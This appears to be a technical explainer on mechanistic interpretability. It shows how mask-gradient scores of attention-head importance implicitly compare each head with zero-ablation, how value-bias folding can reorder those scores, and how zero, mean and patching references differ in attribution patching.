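# The Hidden Baseline in Gradient Estimates of Attention Head Importance

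## Attention heads, ablation and first-order estimates

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. Its layers contain attention heads, small units that move information from one token position to another, and a large model has thousands of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what a trained network computes internally, and they often need to know which heads matter for some behaviour. They can test a head directly by replacing its output with something else and measuring how much the model's answer changes. That takes at least one run of the model per head, so they often use a gradient instead to estimate the effect of every head at once.

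### What a head adds to the residual stream

GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, keeps a vector of 768 numbers at each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its place in the text, and every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added, so it is a running sum:

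$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in that layer, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately.

A head computes its output in three steps. It first multiplies the residual stream at each position by a matrix, which gives a much shorter "value" vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 Small). It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at the current position and all earlier ones. The weights come from comparing positions and applying the softmax function, which makes them positive and sum to one. Finally, a second matrix expands the average back to 768 numbers, and the head adds the result to the stream. Textbooks usually join the averages from all the heads in a layer and then multiply them by one large output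 matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting this matrix into blocks, one per head, and adding the results gives exactly the same total. Each head therefore makes its own contribution, called the head output, or $a$, which has one vector at each token position.

The rest of the model depends on the head only through this sum, so the head's output is easy to replace. After the head produces $a$, we can add a different vector $r$, called the reference activation, to the stream in its place and run the later layers on the altered stream.

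The later layers have to run again because they respond to the change. Although the stream is a sum, changing one term by $r - a$ does not simply change the final stream by $r - a$. As *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains, later MLPs and normalization steps (which rescale the stream) respond non-linearly to the altered input, and attention at later positions picks up the change as well. Sometimes the response opposes the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and found that a later attention layer often offset part of the resulting drop in the logit. In the middle layers, this compensation and a weaker opposing effect from late MLPs together offset about 70% of the drop.

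### A task and a metric

Much of the experimental work on head importance uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied in GPT-2 Small. A sentence names two people and then names one of them again as the giver of something; the model should predict the other person. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses this pair of prompts:

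- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (right answer: Mary)
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" (right answer: John)

The two prompts differ by one word, which changes the correct answer. A convenient measure is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found that the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other's on average, and that GPT-2 Small gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

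They also traced the behaviour to 26 heads, which later researchers can use to partly check their own results. Duplicate token heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they turn attention away from the repeated name. Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The main name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in the usual layer.head notation. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 do the opposite, making the correct name less likely.

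The logit difference is one example of a metric, the single number whose change a researcher measures. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, list other common choices, such as the probability of the correct token or the loss, which is the penalty a model incurs for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. Write $M(a)$ for the value of the metric when the head's output is $a$, with the input and everything before the head held fixed. The effect of a replacement is then a plain difference:

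$$\Delta = M(r) - M(a)$$

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define a component's importance in the same way, as the gap in performance between the model with the component ablated and the full model. The sign of this gap depends on the metric, since removing a helpful head lowers the logit difference but raises the loss.

Many heads have almost no effect. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed the 96 encoder heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it.

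### Choosing the replacement

Nothing so far specifies $r$. Zero-ablation sets it to the zero vector, so the head adds nothing to the stream. Mean-ablation sets it to the head's average output over a stated set of inputs, and the choice of set is part of the definition. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would still have contained information useful for the task.

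Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, drawn at random and independently of the current one. The idea goes back to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing hypotheses about a model's internals. Because a single draw gives a noisy estimate, researchers average the effects over several; McGrath and colleagues used 15. Activation patching also uses the head's output from another run, but the researcher chooses an input that matches the current one except in a chosen detail, as in the pair of prompts above.

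Mean-ablation and resample ablation both replace a head's output using its outputs on other inputs, but they can give different results. Mean-ablation inserts the average of those outputs, while resample ablation inserts them one at a time and averages the effects. Suppose a head's output $a$ is $+1$ on half of all inputs and $-1$ on the other half, and the metric is $a^2$. Mean-ablation inserts 0, so the metric falls from 1 to 0. Resample ablation inserts $+1$ or $-1$, so the metric stays at 1.

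*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a version of activation patching with three runs. The first runs the clean prompt and stores the head outputs, the second runs the corrupted prompt, and the third repeats the corrupted prompt with one head's output replaced by the stored clean one. Zhang and Nanda rescale the logit difference so that 0 means no recovery of the clean behaviour and 1 means full recovery. Other researchers patch corrupted outputs into the clean run and look for patches that break the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that the two directions can give different results. If a behaviour needs two heads together, corrupting either one in the clean run destroys it, but restoring only one in the corrupted run does not bring it back.

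The pair of prompts also limits what patching can find. Both prompts in the example call for a name as the next word, so a head that contributes equally to predicting a name on both will show no effect, however much the model relies on it. Zero-ablation could still detect such a head.

Ablation terminology is not settled. Heimersheim and Nanda give "resample ablation" as another name for activation patching, and Li and Janson use "counterfactual ablation" for the version with a matched input. Researchers also disagree about which replacement best represents a missing head.

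### Slope times distance

Each of these interventions requires rerunning the model. A first-order Taylor estimate avoids the reruns by approximating the metric as linear near the current output.

Take a head whose output is the single number $a = 3$, and let the metric be $M(a) = a^2$, which is 9 here. The slope of this curve is $2a$, so at the starting point it is 6. Now replace the output with 0. The distance moved is $-3$, and slope times distance gives an estimated change of $-18$. The true change is $-9$. Replace the output with 2 instead, and the distance is only $-1$: the estimate is $-6$, against a true change of $-5$. In general,

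$$M(r) - M(a) \approx M'(a)\,(r - a)$$

The same formula applies to a real head output, which has hundreds of entries at each position. The slope becomes a gradient, a list with one slope for each entry. To get the estimate, we multiply each slope by the distance its entry moves and add up the products. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the estimate for activation patching in this form and define its error as the true effect minus the estimate.

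In the toy example, the estimate was far worse for the long move than for the short one because the slope changes along the way. Both estimates used a slope of 6, and they came out as $-18$ and $-6$ only because the replacements differ. An estimate therefore needs a distance as well as a slope, and someone must either choose that distance explicitly or use a method that sets it implicitly.

### What exact ablation costs

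An exact test of every head takes one run per head. The number of heads is the number of layers times the heads per layer (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it needs 144 runs. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads and needs 1,024. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 126 layers of 128 heads and needs 16,128, and each run takes roughly fifty times as much compute as a run of the 8B model.

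These figures are for a single prompt. Zhang and Nanda averaged their IOI results over 500 prompts, which for GPT-2 Small means 72,000 patched runs. Resample ablation with 15 draws per head would multiply that count by 15. Testing each head separately at each token position would also multiply it by the prompt length.

A backward pass avoids this problem. It starts from the metric and works back through the layers with the chain rule, computing the slope of the metric with respect to every intermediate value. Training uses the same computation to get the slopes for the model's weights. Here researchers keep the slopes for the head outputs, and one pass gives them for every head, whether the model has 144 or 16,128.

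Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. One forward and one backward pass together therefore take about as much as three forward passes, regardless of the number of heads. Estimating the effects of activation patching requires one more forward pass, on the other prompt, for a total of about four. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as many. Nanda admits that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch only the important heads position by position. That first step would still take 1,200 forward passes, compared with about four for the estimate.

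In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) start from the same trade-off between one intervention per component and prompt and a single backward pass for all components. They look for good ways to use a small number of exact measurements. Researchers commonly use the gradient as a filter, scoring every head and then running the exact test on those with the highest scores. Kramár and colleagues call this second step verification. A head with too high a score leads to one unnecessary run, but a head with too low a score may never get an exact test, so Nanda considers misses much more harmful than false alarms.

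A head's ranking therefore depends on slope times distance, and popular methods differ in how explicitly they set the distance. Attribution patching, Nanda's estimate of activation patching, measures it to the head's output on a second prompt, which the researcher has to pick. Michel and colleagues instead multiply each head's output by a mask variable and differentiate the loss with respect to that variable, so users of their score never specify a reference activation. This leaves open which replacement the gradient implies, and whether a different one would change which heads rank highest.

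## Why a gradient at a mask of one estimates zero-ablation

The mask-gradient score of Michel and colleagues is a derivative taken with the mask at one. It implicitly uses the zero vector as its reference activation, although no reference appears in the formula, as a short calculation shows.

### From a mask to an inner product

Multiply the output $a$ of one head by a mask variable $\xi$ before adding it to the residual stream. At $\xi = 1$ the model runs as usual, and at $\xi = 0$ the head adds nothing. With the input and everything before the head held fixed, the metric now depends on $\xi$ alone:

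$$g(\xi) = M(\xi a)$$

If $\xi$ changes by a small amount, each entry $a_i$ of the output changes by $a_i$ times that amount, and the metric responds according to its slope for that entry. Adding up the entries gives the derivative at one:

$$g'(1) = \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i} = a \cdot \nabla M(a)$$

This is the inner product of the head output and the gradient, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A single mask covers the whole head, so the sum runs over every entry at every token position. The forward pass computes $a$ and the backward pass computes $\nabla M(a)$, so the code doesn't need a mask.

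To estimate the effect of removing the head, apply slope times distance to $g$. The mask moves from 1 to 0, a distance of $-1$:

$$M(0) - M(a) = g(0) - g(1) \approx -g'(1) = -a \cdot \nabla M(a)$$

The general estimate for a replacement $r$ is $\nabla M(a) \cdot (r - a)$. Setting $r = 0$ turns it into exactly the expression above. In the earlier toy example, with $a = 3$ and $M(a) = a^2$, the masked metric is $g(\xi) = 9\xi^2$. Its slope at one is 18, so the estimated effect of removal is $-18$, the same number as before for replacing 3 with 0. (The true effect is still $-9$. That error comes from curvature and would remain even if everyone agreed that zero was the right replacement.)

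A mask-gradient score measures sensitivity to small changes in the mask and does not require choosing an endpoint, but it does fix a direction, because every value of the mask puts the head's output on the line through $a$ and the origin. Moving the mask to 0.5 halves the output, and the estimated effect is half that of zero-ablation. Moving it to 2 doubles the output, and the estimate is the same size as for zero-ablation but has the opposite sign. These estimates are all multiples of the same derivative, so heads rank in the same order by effect size whichever endpoint we choose. The score can therefore only describe what happens when the output shrinks toward zero or grows away from it. A mask that blended the output with some other vector would give a different derivative.

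### Thirty years of the same product

The idea is much older than transformers. In 1989 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, set out to trim small networks by deleting the units that mattered least. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit. Measuring this takes a full pass through the training set for each unit, so they looked for something cheaper. They multiplied each unit's activity by a coefficient, with zero for a unit that has no influence and one for an ordinary unit. Write $E_\gamma$ for the error when the coefficient is $\gamma$. The derivative at one is the limit of

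$$\frac{E_\gamma - E_1}{\gamma - 1}$$

as $\gamma$ approaches one, and Mozer and Smolensky assumed that this ratio stays about the same all the way down to $\gamma = 0$. There it equals $-(E_0 - E_1)$, so the relevance is approximately minus the derivative. They pointed out that the coefficients never need to change and are "just a bit of notational convenience".

Their first example shows that the estimate can be very inaccurate and still useful. They trained a network on four inputs, one of which was enough to determine the answer. That input's measured relevance was 5.36, but its estimate was only 0.46, less than a tenth of the measured value. The other three inputs all had measured relevances below 0.1 and estimates close to zero, so the estimates still clearly identified the right input.

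The choice of error metric caused Mozer and Smolensky more trouble. In another network, one hidden unit handled a rule covering fifteen of the sixteen cases, and a second handled the exception. When they measured error as the absolute difference between output and target, the rule unit had a relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With the usual squared error, the rule unit ranked lower, at 0.029 against 0.033 for the exception unit. Squared error is nearly flat once the output is close to the target, and the network learned the exception last, so the fifteen well-learned cases contributed very little to the gradient. They therefore trained with squared error but measured relevance with the absolute difference.

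They also noticed the problem discussed in the rest of this section, that a unit with nearly constant activity "could be replaced by a bias" on the next layer. They used this to argue against judging units by the size of their outgoing weights. Yet their measure compares the unit with one whose activity is zero, so a large constant activity can raise the relevance of a unit that a bias could replace. This matters less in their procedure because they retrain the network after each cut, which can restore the lost constant through the biases, but researchers who score heads to understand a fixed model do not retrain it.

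A similar mismatch occurs in work on image recognition. Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015), in *PerforatedCNNs*, sped up convolutional networks by computing outputs at only some positions in an image and filling each skipped position with the value from the nearest computed one. To choose which positions to skip, they estimated how much the loss would change if an output value were replaced with "a neutral value zero". This estimate was the absolute value of the output times its gradient, which they summed over channels and averaged over training images. The score therefore estimated the effect of replacing the output with zero, although the network would receive a neighbouring value instead. In a smooth part of an image, that neighbour may be almost identical to the skipped value, so skipping the position would barely change the loss, even if the product is large.

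The reference gap is the part of a disagreement between two estimates that comes from their different reference activations. It would be easy to remove here, since the Taylor formula in the paper already includes the replacement value. The score worked reasonably well without this correction. On a whole network, the positions it selected did slightly better than a regular grid.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used the same product to prune entire feature maps, the output channels of a convolutional layer. They credit Figurnov and colleagues with a similar metric, which the two groups had found independently. Unlike most later users of the score, they wrote the replacement into the definition. With $C$ for the loss and $h$ for the output of a feature map, their target was

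$$|C(h = 0) - C(h)| \approx \left| h \, \frac{\partial C}{\partial h} \right|$$

They left out the remainder of the Taylor expansion, mainly because it is expensive to compute.

Optimal Brain Damage, an older method, instead assumes that training has already brought the gradient to about zero, and ranks parameters by the second-order term. Molchanov and colleagues replied that the first-order product may average out to zero across examples and still be far from zero on individual ones, so its absolute value is informative. In their implementation, computing the second-order scores took 30 times as long as computing the first-order ones.

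### Michel, Levy and Neubig on attention heads

In 2019 Michel and colleagues took this score over for attention heads and noted that it is equivalent to the one from Molchanov and colleagues. With $\mathcal{L}(x)$ for the loss on input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ for an average over inputs, the importance of head $h$ is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| a_h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial a_h} \right|$$

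They also followed Molchanov and colleagues in dividing each head's score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. A head's overall rank therefore depends partly on the other heads in its layer.

They tested two models. The first, the English-to-French translation model, has three kinds of attention: within the source sentence (the encoder heads), within the translation produced so far, and from the translation back to the source. Each kind has 6 layers of 16 heads, for a total of 288. The second was BERT, a 2018 language model from Google with 144 heads, which they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

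Before using any gradients, they zeroed heads and measured the results. Eight encoder heads had a statistically significant effect, but the effects were small. The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Removing a single encoder head lowered that score by at most 0.53 points and raised it by at most 0.24. When they repeated the single-head removals on text from a different domain, the effects correlated with the original ones at above 0.5 for both models.

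They then removed every head in a layer except one. In most layers, the model performed about as well with only the best head. In the last layer of attention from the translation back to the source, keeping only the best head lowered the model's score by 13.56 BLEU points. Testing heads one at a time is therefore a poor way to predict how many a model can lose together.

Michel and colleagues used the gradient score for that last problem. They ranked all the heads of a model by $I_h$ and zeroed them starting with the lowest-scoring, 10% of the total at each step, without retraining. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm, or roughly 58 heads in each case. Performance fell sharply beyond that.

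Michel and colleagues also tried removing heads in the order of their measured single-head effects. The gradient order was faster to compute and gave better results, which seems odd because the gradient is supposed to approximate the measurement. The measured order even had an advantage on the translation model, because they had measured the single-head effects on the same test set they used to evaluate the pruning.

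This result concerns removing dozens of heads together, for which measuring the effect of removing a single head is only a proxy. It does not show that a gradient predicts the effect of removing one head better than removing it does. The two orders also differ in their metrics and in how they treat sign. The measured order ranks heads by the signed change in BLEU or accuracy, and that change was not statistically significant for 88 of the 96 encoder heads. The gradient order uses the loss, a finer-grained metric, and averages the absolute value of the estimated change. Molchanov and colleagues had already found that pruning by absolute changes in loss worked better than pruning by signed ones. Some of the gradient's advantage may therefore come from averaging absolute changes in loss. Michel and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate these explanations, such as ranking heads by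 the average absolute change in loss under exact zero-ablation.

### The score in 2025 and 2026

In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) call the score "widely adopted" and start from the same formula. They prove that masking a set of heads can raise the loss by at most the sum of the heads' scores plus a term proportional to the squared size of their outputs. The second term contains the outputs because masking moves each one all the way to zero. They criticize the score because two heads can spread their attention very differently and still receive similar scores, so they combine it with a measure of how concentrated each head's attention is. They report gains in model quality of up to 15.2% over the gradient score alone.

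*Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) recomputes the scores after every removal, because removing one head changes the gradients and outputs of the others and makes their scores out of date. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) uses a close relative of the score as a baseline. It multiplies each weight of a head by that weight's gradient and sums the absolute values of the products. For the matrix that produces the head's output, summing the products without absolute values would give exactly $a \cdot \nabla M(a)$ on a given input, because the output is proportional to that matrix, but taking the absolute value of each product breaks this equality.

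Direct measurements of head importance often use a baseline of zero as well. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a head's importance as the rise in loss when a mask zeroes the head, and measures it by running the masked model. It takes the median of the masked loss over examples, because removing a head occasionally makes the loss jump on a few of them. A mask-gradient score estimates the same quantity, apart from the absolute values and the median.

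*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) has the clearest recent statement of the assumption, in an appendix that defines removing a head as setting its output to zero. The estimated rise in loss is then $-a \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(a)$ plus a curvature term. In an idealized case where the gradient is zero on every example and the curvature is the same everywhere, Asiaee shows that the estimate is proportional to the average squared size of the head's output. By that measure, a head with a large output is important even if the output is the same on every input.

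### The value bias

Many transformers have heads whose output contains such a constant. Some models add a fixed vector, the value bias, to each of a head's value vectors. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32d*, notes that GPT-2 has these biases and that modern language models usually omit them.

Write $W_V x_j + b_V$ for the value vector at position $j$, where $x_j$ is the normalized residual stream, and $\alpha_j$ for the attention weight on that position. With $W_O$ for the head's output matrix, the head output is

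$$a = W_O \sum_j \alpha_j (W_V x_j + b_V) = W_O \sum_j \alpha_j W_V x_j + W_O b_V$$

The last step holds because the attention weights sum to one, so the average contains exactly one copy of $b_V$ no matter how the head distributes its attention. The head therefore adds the same vector $c = W_O b_V$ at every position of every input.

The attention layer usually has an output bias too, a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream after summing its heads. We can therefore delete the head's value bias and add $c$ to the output bias instead, which researchers call folding. Folding leaves the residual stream after the layer unchanged on every input, so everything the model computes from it is also unchanged. The gradient with respect to the head's output stays the same, because it depends only on that stream and the layers that follow. But the head's output changes from $a$ to $a - c$, so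 its mask-gradient score changes from $|a \cdot \nabla M|$ to $|(a - c) \cdot \nabla M|$.

If the gradient is $(1, 2)$ and a head's output is $(3, 0)$, all of it from the value bias, the head's score is $3 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 = 3$. After folding, the head's output is $(0, 0)$ and its score is 0. The effect of exact zero-ablation changes in the same way. If the metric is the first entry of the stream plus twice the second, zeroing the head lowers the metric by 3 in the original model and by 0 in the folded one.

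With more heads in the layer, folding can reorder them completely:

| Head | Constant part | Part that depends on the input | Score before folding | Score after folding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (−4, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 |

Together, the heads and the bias taken from them add $(-1, 3)$ to the stream both before and after folding. Before folding, head A ranks first and head C appears useless because the two parts of C's output cancel in the inner product. After folding, C ranks first and A ranks last.

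By changing the head's value bias, we could add to its output any vector $k$ that its output matrix can produce, then subtract $k$ from the output bias. The model would still compute the same function, but $a \cdot \nabla M$ would shift by $k \cdot \nabla M$. On a single input, we could therefore give the head any score, unless the gradient is orthogonal to every such $k$.

A defender of zero might answer that the trained weights are the real ones and that the folded or shifted versions are artificial. But the training loss is identical for every way of splitting the constant between the value biases and the output bias. The split in a finished model comes from its starting weights, the optimizer and any penalty on large weights. I see no reason for a measure of what a head does to depend on that. (Mean-ablation does not have this problem: folding subtracts the same constant from the head's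 output and from its mean, so the distance between them stays the same.)

Asiaee proposes a general test that applies here, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. Asiaee applied it to a different rewriting, for networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying such a unit's output by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. A method that keeps the units with the highest variance fails this test. In one small image classifier, the sets of units it kept before and after rescaling had an overlap of 0.346, where 1 means identical sets and chance gives about a third.

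A mask-gradient score would pass that test, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the output grows, so their product stays the same. It fails when we shift an output by a constant. Variance doesn't change under such a shift, but it does change when we rescale the output.

Zero is a more reasonable baseline in pruning. Deleting a head from the weights and changing nothing else is zero-ablation, so a score that estimates zero-ablation estimates the right effect. But pruning doesn't require a zero baseline. Asiaee shows that one can delete a head, multiply a fixed value vector by the head's output matrix, and add the result to the output bias. The smaller model then behaves as if the head were still writing a constant, with essentially no extra computation.

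### What the software does

The formulas in Michel and colleagues omit biases, so the issue does not arise there. In practice, it depends on how the software stores the model. TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, folds value biases by default when it loads a model through its HookedTransformer class. The reason given in the documentation, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, is that "it doesn't matter which head a bias is associated with". This is true for the model's outputs but not for zero-ablation. The class also has a loading function for unprocessed weights, which leaves the value biases in place. Two researchers could therefore zero the same GPT-2 head in TransformerLens and measure different effects.

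The default also changed recently, when version 3.0 of TransformerLens deprecated HookedTransformer in favour of TransformerBridge. The new class keeps the original weights from Hugging Face (the site that hosts most open models) unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. With these weights, GPT-2's value biases stay inside the heads. A researcher who moves an old zero-ablation script to the new class should expect different numbers for some heads, even though the model makes the same predictions.

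A model without value biases can have the same problem. Many models normalize the residual stream with LayerNorm, which adds a learned bias. That bias passes through the value matrix and adds a constant to each head's output. The library's documentation page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes how the software moves LayerNorm biases into the attention biases. GPT-Neo has no value biases, so the software creates them to hold the LayerNorm biases. By default, HookedTransformer then folds these value biases into the output bias too.

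The mask can go in either of two places without changing the score. Michel and colleagues apply it to the head's finished output. Choi and colleagues, like *Pruning via Causal Attribution*, apply it one step earlier, to the averaged value vectors before the output matrix. Multiplying by a matrix is linear, so scaling the average by $\xi$ also scales the finished output by $\xi$. In both places, the mask multiplies the value bias but not the layer's output bias.

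Llama models have neither value biases nor a bias in their normalization, so their heads contain no constant of this kind to fold, but they can still write nearly the same vector on every input. TransformerLens's documentation mentions that heads often use the first position of the text as a resting place. With causal attention, the first position attends only to itself, so if every prompt starts with the same token, the value vector there is the same on every prompt. A head that puts almost all its attention on that position adds almost the same vector each time, and a mask-gradient score still measures that vector from zero.

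## Other reference activations and the heads they favour

A mask-gradient score measures every head's output from zero, including the output of a head that writes the same vector on every prompt. Measuring from somewhere else takes very little extra work. The gradient stays the same, and only the vector at the far end of the distance changes:

$$\hat\Delta(r) = \nabla M(a) \cdot (r - a)$$

The hat marks an estimate of the true effect, $M(r) - M(a)$. Write $a'$ for the head's output on a second, corrupted prompt and $\mu$ for its average output over a stated set of inputs. Each choice of $r$ then gives an estimate of a different exact intervention:

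| Reference $r$ | Estimate | Exact intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0$ | $-\nabla M(a) \cdot a$ | zero-ablation |
| $a'$ | $\nabla M(a) \cdot (a' - a)$ | activation patching |
| $\mu$ | $\nabla M(a) \cdot (\mu - a)$ | mean-ablation |

The references differ a little in how much compute they require. A zero reference takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt, and a corrupted prompt adds a second forward pass. A mean reference takes a forward pass for every input in the reference set, but researchers can compute the mean once and reuse it.

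The reference activations also differ in how much care they take to use. A zero reference needs no second prompt. When $a'$ does come from a second prompt, subtracting $a$ from it only makes sense if the two prompts line up token by token, because a head output has one vector per token position. This makes the prompts harder to write. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit that generates corrupted prompts automatically, filters out pairs with different token counts before computing any scores.

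We can also get all of these estimates from a mask that blends the head's output with the reference instead of shrinking it. Let the head output $\xi a + (1 - \xi) r$. At $\xi = 1$ the model runs as usual, and at $\xi = 0$ the head outputs $r$. The derivative at $\xi = 1$ is $\nabla M(a) \cdot (a - r)$, the negative of the estimate above. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses a mask of this kind to mix a component's clean and corrupted activations. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* defines attribution patching in nearly the same way, as the derivative of the metric when a component's activation starts to shift toward its value on the other prompt. Differentiating with respect to a mask therefore doesn't require a zero reference. Mask-gradient scores have one because they multiply the output by the mask and add nothing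 in its place.

If the gradient is zero, every head gets an estimate of zero for every choice of $r$. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that this happens with KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions have moved from the original ones. KL divergence is zero for the intact model and can't be negative, so the intact model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The paper used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference instead.

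### Attribution patching, exactly

Nanda starts from the version of activation patching that copies clean outputs into the corrupted run and looks for patches that restore the right answer. The estimate takes three passes through the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and store every head's output, $a_{\text{clean}}$.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store every head's output, $a_{\text{corr}}$.
3. Run backward from the metric on the corrupted prompt to get its gradient with respect to every head's output.

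With $M_{\text{corr}}$ for the metric as a function of one head's output in the corrupted run, the estimated effect of patching that head is

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla M_{\text{corr}}(a_{\text{corr}})$$

In code, this is an elementwise product followed by a sum. The same stored results are used for every head, so a pair of prompts needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads the model has. The sum can cover all positions or be taken at each position separately, which gives a score for each position without any extra passes.

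Kramár and colleagues patch in the other direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean run. Their estimate for one pair is

$$\hat I = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla M_{\text{clean}}(a_{\text{clean}})$$

and their score for a head is the average of $|\hat I|$ over pairs. The cost is again two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. The quantity they want to estimate is slightly different: they define a head's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, and then take absolute values before averaging in the estimate, so that positive and negative effects on different pairs don't cancel. Syed and colleagues had done the same for the connections between components, which they score with the same first-order formula.

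Both definitions fit the general formula, but Nanda takes the corrupted output as the starting point $a$ and the clean one as the reference $r$, while Kramár and colleagues do the reverse. Swapping the roles flips the sign of the distance and moves the gradient to the other run, so the two estimates can differ in size. The examples below follow Kramár and colleagues, with $a$ for the clean output and $a'$ for the corrupted one.

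Researchers use the name "attribution patching" for estimates with different references. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses "AtP", the usual abbreviation, for gradient times activation, which is the estimate with a reference of zero. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) starts attribution patching from a corrupted run and uses the head's mean over clean prompts as the reference. AtP scores from two papers could therefore measure quite different things, even for the same heads in the same model.

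Nanda's own description allows the patched-in value to be anything, including zeros, a mean or a random sample, though the run that supplies the gradient should be a sensible one. Kramár and colleagues use a stricter definition that only admits values the model produces on some prompt. This rules out zero and mean references, although they expect their improvements to the method to work with those as well. They base this on a test with two unrelated snippets of text as the clean and corrupted prompts, where attribution patching was only somewhat less effective than on matched pairs. That test measured how much compute it takes to find the components with the largest effects for a given reference using the estimates, so it isn't evidence that the same components have the largest effects for every reference.

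### The reference gap

Suppose two researchers score the same head on the same prompt with the same gradient, and one uses zero while the other uses the mean. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives

$$\hat\Delta(\mu) - \hat\Delta(0) = \nabla M(a) \cdot (\mu - a) + \nabla M(a) \cdot a = \nabla M(a) \cdot \mu$$

This is the reference gap between the two estimates. It is exact, whatever the shape of the metric, because both estimates use the same linear approximation. It depends on the head's current output only through the gradient, and it equals the effect that the average output would have if the metric were linear.

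The output can be split into its average and its deviation from the average, $a = \mu + d$. The zero estimate is then $-\nabla M(a) \cdot \mu - \nabla M(a) \cdot d$ and the mean estimate is $-\nabla M(a) \cdot d$, so the gap between them is $-\nabla M(a) \cdot \mu$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the exact interventions in the same terms, with zero-ablation removing the reference mean and the variation around it, and mean-ablation removing only the variation.

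The gap between the two estimates depends on the mean's direction as well as its size. If $\mu$ is orthogonal to the gradient, it has no first-order effect on the metric and the two estimates agree, however large it is. Even a modest mean can matter a lot if it points along the gradient, and it can either add to the effect of the variation or cancel it. Dividing every score by the size of the head's output, for example, would therefore not correct a ranking made with the wrong reference.

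Most published scores are absolute values. On any one prompt, the absolute scores for zero and the mean differ by at most $|\nabla M(a) \cdot \mu|$, the gap between the signed estimates. They can differ by less. For example, signed estimates of $-3$ and $3$ differ by 6, but their absolute values are equal.

The same subtraction works for any pair of references, so $\hat\Delta(r_1)$ and $\hat\Delta(r_2)$ differ by $\nabla M(a) \cdot (r_1 - r_2)$. Like mean-ablation, attribution patching avoids the value-bias problem, because folding shifts $a$ and $a'$ by the same constant.

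### Mean and resample references give the same average

For a single resample-ablation draw $r$, the estimate differs from the one for the mean by $\nabla M(a) \cdot (r - \mu)$. Now average over many draws from the same inputs that define $\mu$. The gradient comes from the current run and is the same for every draw, so it can move outside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla M(a) \cdot (r - a)\big] = \nabla M(a) \cdot (\mathbb{E}_r[r] - a) = \nabla M(a) \cdot (\mu - a)$$

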